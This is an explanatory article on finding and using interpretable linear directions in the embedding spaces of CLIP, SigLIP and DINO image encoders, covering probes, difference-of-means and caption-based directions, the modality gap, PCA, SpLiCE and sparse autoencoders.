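# Interpretable directions in the embedding space of CLIP-style image encoders: finding them, editing images with them and explaining classifiers

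## CLIP-style encoders and the idea of a direction

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Image search, classification and generation all rely on embeddings because pictures with similar content get similar numbers. People can rarely interpret a single number in the list, but they can often interpret a combination of them. An embedding can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Faces that look older tend to lie further along a roughly straight line in this space than faces that look younger, and the same seems to be true of many other attributes. Researchers use the directions of these lines to rank images, edit them, and find out what a classifier responds to.

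Much of this work builds on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, or on one of its successors.

### Learning from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model, describes the training task as "predicting which caption goes with which image".

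A CLIP-style model has two networks, one that encodes images and one that encodes text, and both produce vectors with the same number of entries. The model then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one. The dot product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries) therefore equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

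Training runs in batches. Take n pairs, with image embeddings x₁ to xₙ and caption embeddings y₁ to yₙ, and compute all n² cosines. For image i, a softmax function converts its n cosines into probabilities:

p(caption j | image i) = exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t xᵢ·yₖ)

Training also adjusts the multiplier t, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest cosine. The loss for image i is −log p(caption i | image i), which is small when the image's own caption gets nearly all the probability. The loss for each caption is calculated in the same way across all the images, and the total loss averages the image and caption losses. Lowering the total loss moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart, which is why the method is called "contrastive". The method treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, but this is not always true, since two beach photos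 in the same batch could easily fit each other's captions.

The finished model can classify pictures with no further training. To sort portraits into children and elderly people, for example, a user writes two captions, "A photo of a child." and "A photo of an elderly person.", and runs both through the text encoder. The user then assigns each portrait to the caption whose vector has the higher cosine with the portrait's vector. With t at 100, even cosines as close as 0.27 and 0.24 become probabilities of about 95 and 5 per cent. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. Arithmetically, it is a linear classifier that uses each caption's vector as the weights for one class and computes each score as a dot product.

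### SigLIP and the DINO family

CLIP's softmax compares each image with every caption in the batch at once. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treats each combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no problem. It predicts a match with probability σ(t x·y + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is a learned offset. A batch of 32,000 pairs gives about a billion combinations, and all but 32,000 of them are mismatches, so b starts at −10 to put the untrained network's probability of a match close to zero. The sigmoid loss clearly beat the softmax in batches smaller than about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew.

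SigLIP's embedding space has almost the same geometry as CLIP's. The embeddings still have length one, and captions still serve as classes. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP also has CLIP's modality gap, meaning that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the common space.

Unlike CLIP, DINO is trained without text. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) takes several crops of each picture, two large and the rest small. A "student" network receives all the crops, and a "teacher" network of the same design receives only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every picture, so the method centres and sharpens the teacher's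 outputs to prevent this.

*DINOv2* (2023) was trained on 142 million curated images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the recipe to a network of 6.7 billion parameters and roughly 1.7 billion web images, and aligned it with text only after the main training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) brings the two approaches together. It keeps the sigmoid loss, adds a captioning task and uses DINO-style training for the last fifth of the run. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, base-size encoders reach zero-shot accuracies of 68.3 per cent for CLIP, 76.2 for SigLIP and 78.2 for SigLIP 2.

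These differences affect how directions arise and how they can be found. CLIP's loss depends on an embedding only through dot products, so whatever helps to tell captions apart has to show up in a dot product. Captions mention toddlers and grandmothers, so training favours embeddings from which age can be read in this way. DINO's training doesn't directly favour this, because a three-layer network sits between its features and its loss, and users take the features from before that network. Any linear directions in those features are a by-product. Linear classifiers still work well on them (Caron and colleagues reached 80.1 per cent on ImageNet), so directions can capture a lot of the information in DINO's features. But DINO on its own has no text encoder, so its directions have to be found from images.

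### Directions, scores and probes

A direction is a unit vector in embedding space, chosen so that moving an embedding along it should change one attribute. An image's projection score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction, which researchers interpret as the amount of the attribute in the image.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a photo of a child has the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and a photo of an elderly person has the embedding (0.60, 0.80), both of length one. Subtracting the child's embedding from the elderly person's gives (−0.36, 0.52), a vector of length 0.63, and dividing by that length gives the direction (−0.57, 0.82). A new photo has the embedding (0.80, 0.60).

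| Photo | Embedding | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Child | (0.96, 0.28) | −0.32 |
| New photo | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.04 |
| Elderly person | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.32 |

The new face falls between the other two, slightly closer to the elderly person. The score of 0.04 shows where the face ranks, but converting it to an age in years would require photos of people whose ages are known.

We can also move the new photo's embedding along the direction. Adding 0.3 times the direction gives (0.63, 0.85), and scaling this back to length one gives (0.60, 0.80), which is the elderly person's embedding. Real encoders don't give such tidy results. Embeddings in this example can only move along a circle, so only "age" can change. With a thousand dimensions, the difference between two photos' embeddings also includes the background, lighting, pose and everything else that sets the photos apart.

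Using many labelled images reduces the effect of such accidental differences. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on embeddings from a frozen encoder. It computes w·x + b for an embedding x, and its weight vector w, scaled to length one, is a direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study networks layer by layer, and found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. A probe's weights, a caption's embedding and the difference between two photos' embeddings all give directions in the embedding space, but they differ in how much they pick up besides the intended attribute.

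A straight step leaves the sphere on which the embeddings lie, so it isn't obvious that straight lines should work in this space. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the softmax. In a CLIP-type model, the log-probability of a caption together with an image equals the dot product of their embeddings plus a constant, so factors that multiply as probabilities add as vectors. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, caption embeddings split exactly into a sum (one vector for "old" or "young", another for "man" or "woman") if and only if those factors are independent given any image under the model's probabilities. The step from "young man" to "old man" is then the same vector as the step from "young woman" to "old woman".

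Real captions meet that condition only roughly. Trager and colleagues mention "green house" as an awkward case, because the phrase has a meaning of its own. The proof is also about captions, so how neatly the embeddings of photographs split has to be measured. Trager and colleagues add that the origin of the space has no universal meaning, and that the zero vector is not the embedding of an empty caption. This is a good reason to work with differences between embeddings.

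### Where the idea came from

The idea of a direction is older than CLIP and came from work on language. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words corresponds to a characteristic offset between their vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the famous example, in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The method works less consistently than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

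A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an image generator that turns a random vector, its latent code, into a picture. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) extended the King-and-Queen arithmetic to the latent codes of generated faces. The results were unstable with one example per concept, but averaging the latent codes of three examples gave consistent faces.

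Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, made the search for directions systematic. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for age, gender, smile, glasses and pose. For each attribute, they then trained a linear classifier on the latent codes of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. The attribute's direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and a face's signed distance from the boundary is its score along that direction.

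Much the same construction already existed for image-recognition networks. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, posted in 2017 and published in 2018) defines a concept activation vector. To find one, the researchers collected examples of a concept (about 30 pictures from a search engine in some experiments), trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to separate them from random pictures, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Sorting other images by their similarity to this vector is a quick way to check what it has captured. For example, when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes.

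CLIP then made it possible to find directions without labelled pictures. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) took the normalised difference between the embeddings of two captions, one about an adult lion and one about a lion cub, and used it to make a lion in a picture look younger. They remark that finding such directions in GANs involves "luck and diligent manual examination".

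### Three claims about a direction

Someone who speaks of "the age direction" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that age can be read from an embedding's position along the direction, that moving along it changes age and nothing else, or that the model itself uses it.

Reading is the easiest to test, though the result depends heavily on the images. The age boundary that Shen and colleagues found agreed with the scoring network on 97.9 per cent of held-out faces from the two extremes, but on only 75.3 per cent of all the generated faces, many of which are ambiguous in age. The scoring network also makes mistakes of its own. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this type has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

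A direction can pass that test and still work poorly for editing. When Shen and colleagues made faces older, the faces also tended to turn male. The cosine was 0.49 between their age and gender directions and 0.38 between age and glasses. They attribute this partly to the training photos, in which old people were more often men with glasses. To correct for it, they subtract the overlap. If a is the age direction and g the gender direction, then a − (a·g)g has no gender component left.

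This worked in the latent spaces of the older generator tested, but not in one of the two latent spaces of the newer StyleGAN. There, moving along the age direction also added glasses, even though the age and glasses directions were almost at right angles, which left almost nothing to subtract. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit along one will leave the other attribute unchanged.

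Use is the hardest of the three to establish, as the toy example shows. A classifier that scores photos with the weights (0.82, 0.57), at right angles to the age direction, gives the child and the elderly person the same score, 0.95. Age is perfectly readable in the embeddings, but a step along the age direction doesn't change the score. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses whether information is readable with whether it is used, and they stress that a probe alone cannot show that a network relies on the information the probe detects.

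Kim and colleagues' method includes a test of whether a network relies on a concept. They calculate how fast the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes as its internal vector moves a tiny step along the direction for a concept, such as "striped". They then report the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. Because any random set of pictures also yields a direction, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times against fresh random pictures, and keep only results where the share differs consistently from one half.

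For an encoder such as CLIP, there are two separate questions about whether the age direction is used. One is whether a classifier that takes the embedding, the encoder's final output, as input responds to that direction. The other is whether the encoder's earlier layers compute anything like age while producing the embedding.

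## Computing a direction from labelled images or from text

Researchers commonly compute the direction for a chosen attribute in one of five ways. In the formulas below, x is an image's embedding, a is the age label of the person in the image, and t is a caption's embedding. Each method ends by scaling the resulting vector to length one.

| Method | Input | Vector before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression or classifier | Images with age labels | The w that minimises Σᵢ(aᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖² |
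| Difference of means | A group of old faces and a group of young faces | Mean x of the old group − mean x of the young group |
| Two extremes | One very old face and one very young face | x of the old face − x of the young face |
| One caption | "A photo of an elderly person." | t of the caption |
| Text-difference direction | The same caption and "A photo of a child." | t of the first caption − t of the second |

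### Directions from images

Linear regression finds the weights w that predict the age labels with the smallest squared error, and the λ term penalises large weights. A linear classifier is similar but predicts a group, such as "old" or "young", instead of a number. Regression can learn from middle-aged faces as well as the extremes, but it needs a fair number of labels. With fewer images than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the labels perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the regression returns. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tried 30 random combinations of training settings for each pair of encoder and dataset. On Adience, a collection of face photos in eight age groups, using about 1,000 of the more than 11,000 labelled photos gave 95 per cent of the full set's improvement over an untrained encoder.

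The difference of means has no settings to tune and needs only two groups, but it includes everything else that differs on average between them. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) uses a variant that pairs each image in one group with an image in the other, making the total distance within pairs as small as possible, and then averages the differences. Since every image belongs to exactly one pair, this average equals the plain difference of means, but the individual differences also show whether the change points the same way in each pair. This is a stricter test than whether a classifier can separate the two groups, because groups can be separable without any consistent direction leading from one to the other.

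Subtracting one extreme example from another takes the least work. On Adience, a direction computed from two extreme photos ordered faces by age far better than regression on equally few labelled photos. But accidental differences between the two photos can outweigh the difference in age. Suppose embeddings typically lie three times as far from their own group's mean as the two group means lie from each other. The difference between one old face and one young face then has a cosine of only about 0.23 with the difference of means. Averaging 100 faces on each side raises this to about 0.92. Averaging removes accidental differences between individual photos, but not differences that run through a whole group.

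### Reading an attribute and writing it

Even with unlimited images, regression and the difference of means usually give different directions. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, where the first is age in decades plus brightness and the second is brightness alone. Suppose also that bright and dim photos show people of the same ages. These embeddings aren't scaled to length one, so that the numbers stay whole.

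| Photo | Age | Brightness | Embedding | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | (7, 4) | 3 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | (6, 1) | 5 | 6 |

The best predictor of age has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of brightness. The weights (1, 0) put the photos in the wrong order by age. But when a person gets 20 years older in the same light, only the first number changes, so age moves the embedding along (1, 0).

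To make the person in photo A as old as the person in photo B, we can move photo A's embedding two steps along (1, 0). This gives (9, 4), the embedding of a fifty-year-old in the original light. One step along (1, −1) gives (8, 3), which also has an age of 5, but the brightness drops to 3. Editing with (1, −1), the best direction for measuring age, would therefore darken the photo as well as age the face.

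The example adapts one from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which is about brain recordings. One sensor might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another the heartbeat alone. A classifier gives both sensors equally strong weights, although only the first picks up the brain signal. In the paper's extreme case, a surgeon relies on such weights to decide where to cut.

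A classifier can even give the larger weight to an uninformative sensor. In another of their examples, two conditions have average readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second sensor doesn't distinguish them. But random fluctuations in the two sensors are correlated, so the best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice as much weight as the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second.

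Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a "filter" and the writing direction a "pattern", and give a formula for turning a filter w into its pattern p:

p = Σw / var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. In the brightness example, the formula turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The two directions are the same if all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which is unlikely in a trained encoder.

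In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept activation vectors, the classifier-based directions that Kim and colleagues introduced. They show that with two groups the pattern is the difference of means, apart from its length. They then tested both kinds of direction on datasets where they knew the true direction because they had altered some of the pictures themselves, for example by stamping a date onto photos of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. The true direction for each picture is the change in the network's internal vector when the alteration is made. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image-recognition network, the difference of means pointed closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights did, but the weights were better at identifying which pictures had been altered.

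The choice of method affects tests of what a network relies on. Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on images of synthetic birds. Each species had one defining part, such as its wings, and the other parts varied at random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Kim and colleagues' test gave two of the networks the highest possible score when it used the difference of means, but understated their reliance on the part when it used classifier weights. For the third network, every method gave a perfect score. None of the networks was a CLIP-style encoder. The algebra is the same for those encoders, but the size of the discrepancy could differ.

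Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that a concept needs both directions. If age changes an embedding along s and a distracting factor changes it along d, a good reading direction w satisfies w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so it responds to age but not to the distracting factor. In the brightness example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). They use w to detect a concept and s to examine how a prediction would change if more of the concept were present. By this reasoning, regression suits sorting an album by age, and the difference of means suits editing a face.

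A reading direction also doesn't show how much of the embedding the attribute accounts for. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, therefore predict the embedding from the attributes and measure the share of the embedding's variance that this explains. They simulated networks that receive a scrambled version of two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a wide network with random, untrained weights, but the numbers explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in the network's output. The share was 99 per cent after training with a strong penalty on large weights and 78 per cent after training without the penalty, although the probe's score was perfect for both trained networks.

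Six pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv3, had more of this structure than a random network but much less than the ideal. A single attribute such as age would explain little of the variance in any encoder that also represents backgrounds, clothes and everything else, so Kutluozen and colleagues compare each result with a ceiling. For one attribute, the ceiling is the share of variance along the embedding's most variable direction.

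### Why captions need subtracting

A caption gives a direction without any labelled images, but the modality gap separates caption embeddings from image embeddings. Zhou, Zhong and Öztireli (2022), in *CLIP-PAE*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.25 between a photo of a dog and the word "dog", compared with 0.84 between photos of a dog and a cat, and 0.94 between the words "dog" and "cat". On the unit sphere, the dog photo is therefore more than twice as far from the word "dog" as from the cat photo.

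*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) expresses the gap as a vector, the mean image embedding minus the mean caption embedding. Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Liang and colleagues with identifying it in 2022. They suggested that the two encoders' embeddings start in separate narrow cones because the initial weights are random, and that the contrastive loss keeps them apart. Other proposed causes are mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that omit much of what the image contains. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that if the embeddings start in tight clusters, minimising the contrastive loss leads to solutions in which one constant vector separates images from captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*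 (2026) nonetheless concludes that the mechanism that produces the gap is still not understood.

The gap does little harm to zero-shot classification, because that compares several captions with the same image. If every caption embedding contains the same offset m, the offset adds the same amount, x·m, to each caption's score. But x·m can vary from image to image, so when many photos are sorted by one caption, some rank higher for reasons unrelated to age. To correct for this, *Hide and Seek* (2026) estimates m by averaging the embeddings of a large, varied set of words, then subtracts that average from each caption embedding. The caption also describes more than age, so a sharp, typical photo of a person might score well on "A photo of an elderly person." partly because it closely matches "a photo of a person".

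A text-difference direction removes both problems at once if the two captions share all their other words. The cancellation is easiest to see in the model that *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) uses, in which an image embedding equals the embedding of its caption plus a constant gap g plus random noise ε. Write this out for an old face and a young face:

x₁ = t₁ + g + ε₁

x₀ = t₀ + g + ε₀

x₁ − x₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (ε₁ − ε₀)

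The gap disappears whatever its size, but only if it is constant. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) supports that assumption, since the distance between an image and its caption hardly varied across the pairs in two standard datasets.

If the noise terms ε₁ and ε₀ are independent, subtracting them doubles the noise variance. When the two captions mean nearly the same thing, t₁ − t₀ is short and the noise can be much larger. Averaging over many pairs of captions and images would reduce random noise but not any systematic difference between how the two encoders represent age.

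### How far text and image directions agree

There is good evidence that image and caption embeddings differ systematically. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that shifting them to a common mean leaves the two distributions almost as far apart as before, so they differ in shape as well as position.

In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compared the distances between pairs of captions with the distances between the corresponding pairs of images, using simple coloured shapes. The correlation was 0.51 overall and 0.71 for triangles. For circles it was −0.21, so colours with closer captions tended, if anything, to have images that were further apart. They also fitted a linear map from caption embeddings to image embeddings. It reduced the distance between the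 two sets by 85 per cent but barely changed a measure of the mismatch in their internal structure, which went from 0.00580 to 0.00578.

The distance between two embeddings is the length of their difference vector, so the correlation would be 1 if subtracting captions always gave the same vector as subtracting images. The result of 0.51 rules out perfect agreement, but it compares only lengths, so it doesn't measure the angle between an age direction computed from text and one computed from images.

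A clearer mismatch appears when a scene contains two objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on choosing between a caption such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. It was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50. Yet linear probes identified the colour of a particular object at least 95 per cent of the time from image embeddings and at least 99 per cent of the time from caption embeddings. Both encoders therefore represent which colour belongs to which object in a linearly readable form, but they represent it differently. A linear transformation of the caption embeddings, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, clearly improved the matching, so a linear map trained this way can correct at least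 part of the mismatch.

The available comparison for age is indirect. Sonthalia and colleagues searched 100 pairs of captions for the best text-difference direction and 500 captions for the best single-caption direction. The best difference ordered the faces in Adience with a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.92 for regression on images. Subtracting one caption from another doesn't always help. For crowd size, the best single caption beat the best difference on all three datasets.

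Closing the modality gap may not solve these problems. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) explains why doing so can make classification worse. A classifier chooses among captions by ranking their scores, and bringing images and captions closer on average can worsen that ranking. Removing a constant gap would not change a text-difference direction, because the subtraction has already removed it.

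### When attributes go together

Shen and colleagues found that an age direction can also pick up attributes that correlate with age, such as being male or wearing glasses. A direction can pick up grey hair in the same way.

If an embedding's first number is age and its second is the greyness of the hair, both scaled to a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.6, then greyness rises by 0.6 on average for every unit that age rises. The difference between the mean embeddings of old and young people therefore points along (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), the direction of age alone. More photos with the same correlation would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

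With regression, by contrast, the best weights for predicting age are (1, 0) if both numbers are exact, so grey hair doesn't leak in. But if the first number is a noisy measure of age, grey hair helps predict age and gets some weight. The best weights are (0.80, 0.12) with a noise variance of 0.16 and (0.50, 0.30) with a variance of 0.64. Leakage into a regression direction is therefore worst for attributes that the encoder represents poorly.

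Whether this counts as an error depends on what the direction is for, and can't be determined from the embeddings. Grey hair is arguably part of looking old, glasses are much less so, and a surplus of old men is an accident of which images were collected.

Sonthalia and colleagues' regression directions show some signs of leakage. An age direction from UTKFace, another set of face photos, had a cosine of 0.22 with a direction for image quality from an unrelated dataset. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. The Adience age direction had a cosine of only 0.05 with the same quality direction, which suggests that the overlap comes from the photos in UTKFace and not from a general link between age and quality. The two age directions had a cosine of just 0.36 with each other. Because these are reading directions, they can differ when each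 has different distractions to cancel, even if age moves embeddings the same way in both datasets.

The usual fix, which Shen and colleagues used, is to project out the unwanted attribute by subtracting the age direction's component along that attribute's direction, g. If g is the true direction for grey hair, (0, 1), this turns (1, 0.6) into (1, 0), as intended. But g is usually computed from the same photos as the age direction. Grey-haired people in those photos are older on average, so the difference of means for hair points along (0.6, 1). Projecting this out of (1, 0.6) leaves a vector along (1, −0.6), and an edit along that vector would make a face older while removing grey hair.

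Predicting the embedding from both labels together avoids the overcorrection. This measures how the embedding changes with age among people with equally grey hair, and in this example it recovers (1, 0) for age and (0, 1) for hair. The general form of Haufe and colleagues' formula makes the same adjustment when a model extracts several correlated factors. The adjustment needs photos in which the attributes vary separately, such as photos of young people with grey hair. If every old person in the collection has grey hair and no young person does, no calculation on those photos can separate the two attributes.

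Projection also discards anything that the two attributes really do share, so an age direction without its grey-hair component may order faces less well and produce less convincing edits. To keep a linear glasses detector's score unchanged during an edit, one has to project out that detector's own weights, which are a reading direction, and a different detector's score could still change. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. They suspect that the lack of separation explains one of their poorer results, in which they retrained a network to ignore brightness in hand X-rays. On a test set in which every X-ray was brightened, using the difference of means raised accuracy from 48 to 67 per cent, while using a logistic classifier's weights raised it to 74.

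Captions make it easy to balance the attributes in advance. Trager and colleagues isolate the contribution of one word by averaging over the contexts in which it appears. For the captions "old man", "old woman", "young man" and "young woman", the mean embedding of the two "old" captions minus the mean of all four gives a vector for "old" that weights the two sexes equally. This balances only the attributes that the captions mention. If the text encoder has learned to associate the word "old" with grey hair, the vector will still contain that association, and removing it would take further captions that vary hair colour and age independently.

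## Finding directions without labels

Regression, the difference of means and caption subtraction all start from a chosen attribute. Researchers can also start from unlabelled embeddings, find directions that describe them efficiently, and work out afterwards what each direction means. This can reveal attributes that nobody thought to look for, but a direction found this way may not match any attribute that has a name.

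### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. It subtracts the mean embedding and finds the unit vector v that maximises vᵀΣv, the variance of the projection scores, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Each later component is the unit vector with the most variance among those at right angles to all earlier components. Of any m directions, the first m components reconstruct the embeddings with the least squared error from m numbers per image.

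A PCA component need not correspond to a single attribute. Suppose age moves an embedding along (1, 0), smiling moves it along (0.6, 0.8), and the two vary independently, each with variance 1. The first component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two directions, so its score rises both when a face gets older and when it smiles more. The second component is (−0.45, 0.89), and its score rises with smiling and falls with age. PCA would recover the two attributes only if they were uncorrelated, moved embeddings at right angles and had different variances.

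PCA also gives at most one component per dimension, while an encoder may represent far more attributes than it has dimensions.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods separate objects. They made twelve sets of collages, each showing four objects from a pool of 9 to 20. For each object, they picked the one direction whose score best predicted whether the object was in the collage. With SigLIP embeddings, PCA's directions were right 81 per cent of the time on average, while always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the pool.

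### SpLiCE: an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the problem of naming directions by using only directions that already have names. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of web captions, leaving out near-duplicates.
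2. Run each through CLIP's text encoder, subtract the mean of all these embeddings, and scale the results to length one. They form the columns of a matrix C.
3. Subtract the mean image embedding from the embedding of the image to be described, and scale the result to length one. Call this z. Subtracting the two means removes the constant part of the modality gap.
4. Find the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λΣₖwₖ. The λ term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

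Usually 5 to 20 words keep a positive weight. For example, photos of curly-coated retrievers have the largest weights on "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

Bhalla and colleagues measured what this loses by turning the weights back into embeddings and using them for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy stayed at 96 per cent on one dataset and fell on three others, from 67 to 66 per cent, from 90 to 86 and from 92 to 83. But the rebuilt embeddings often pointed no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors did. The researchers think the missing part is mostly noise, but it could include fine differences in a graded attribute. Zero-shot classification might not reveal such a loss, because it only tests distinctions that short captions can express, which a vocabulary of short phrases is likely to preserve.

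Antonyms are, on average, far from opposite directions in SpLiCE. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine was 0.72 before subtracting the means and 0.14 afterwards, whereas true opposites would have a cosine of −1. If "young" and "old" are typical, SpLiCE represents an older appearance by lowering the weight on one word and raising it on another. The added weight may go to nouns rather than adjectives. Nouns take most of the weight in every dataset tested, perhaps because a noun such as "lemon" already implies "yellow", and "grandmother" could imply age in the same way.

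SpLiCE can reveal patterns in a dataset without anyone asking about them. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the top ten words for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 pictures in that class and found at least 70 of women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. However, the words describe CLIP's embedding, not necessarily the picture. "Doll" was the seventh most common word for photos of kimonos, although every photo showed a real person.

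### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of directions. For an embedding x, it computes an activation fₖ for each feature k, and then rebuilds the embedding from the features that are active:

fₖ = max(0, wₖ·(x − b) + βₖ)

x̂ = b + Σₖ fₖdₖ

Training adjusts the vectors wₖ and dₖ and the offsets b and βₖ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣₖfₖ

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the λ term penalizes activations, so most of them are zero for any one image. The vectors dₖ have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making dₖ longer and fₖ smaller. Each feature has a reading direction, wₖ, and a writing direction, dₖ, which can differ, just as the regression and difference-of-means directions can.

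Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated images can use more features than simple ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on CLIP and SigLIP, reports that a sparse autoencoder captures less of the variance in CLIP's embeddings when fewer features are allowed to be active per image. It captured 31 per cent with one active feature, 67 per cent with 20 and 75 per cent with 50.

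In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on image and caption embeddings together, using four models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Almost every feature responded only to images or only to captions, so running the word "elderly" through the text encoder may not activate the feature that responds to photos of elderly people. But many of these features pointed almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from captions, so an image feature and a caption feature can still encode related content.

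### Naming features and testing the names

The usual way to name a feature is to look at the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's internal vectors for small image patches. One feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

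The 2025 paper on CLIP and SigLIP also measures how close a feature comes to having a single meaning. Its score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top images for two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79 per cent of the time overall, 56 per cent when the two features had similar scores and 94 per cent when the scores were far apart.

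The best individual number in CLIP's embedding scored only 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the type and size of the dictionary. A feature that responds only to a few near-identical photos could get a perfect score. But even in a dictionary with no more features than the embedding has numbers, about 90 per cent of the features scored higher than the original numbers.

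The score favours concepts whose examples look alike. A flag, a skyline and a pavement look very different, so the Brazil feature would probably score badly, as would an age feature that responded to both faces and hands.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) build sparsity into the encoder itself. They set negative numbers in CLIP's output to zero and widen the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. When no number can be negative, a mismatched image and caption can have a dot product near zero only if few of the same numbers are active (above zero) in both. The contrastive loss therefore encourages sparsity without an extra penalty, and fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers end up active.

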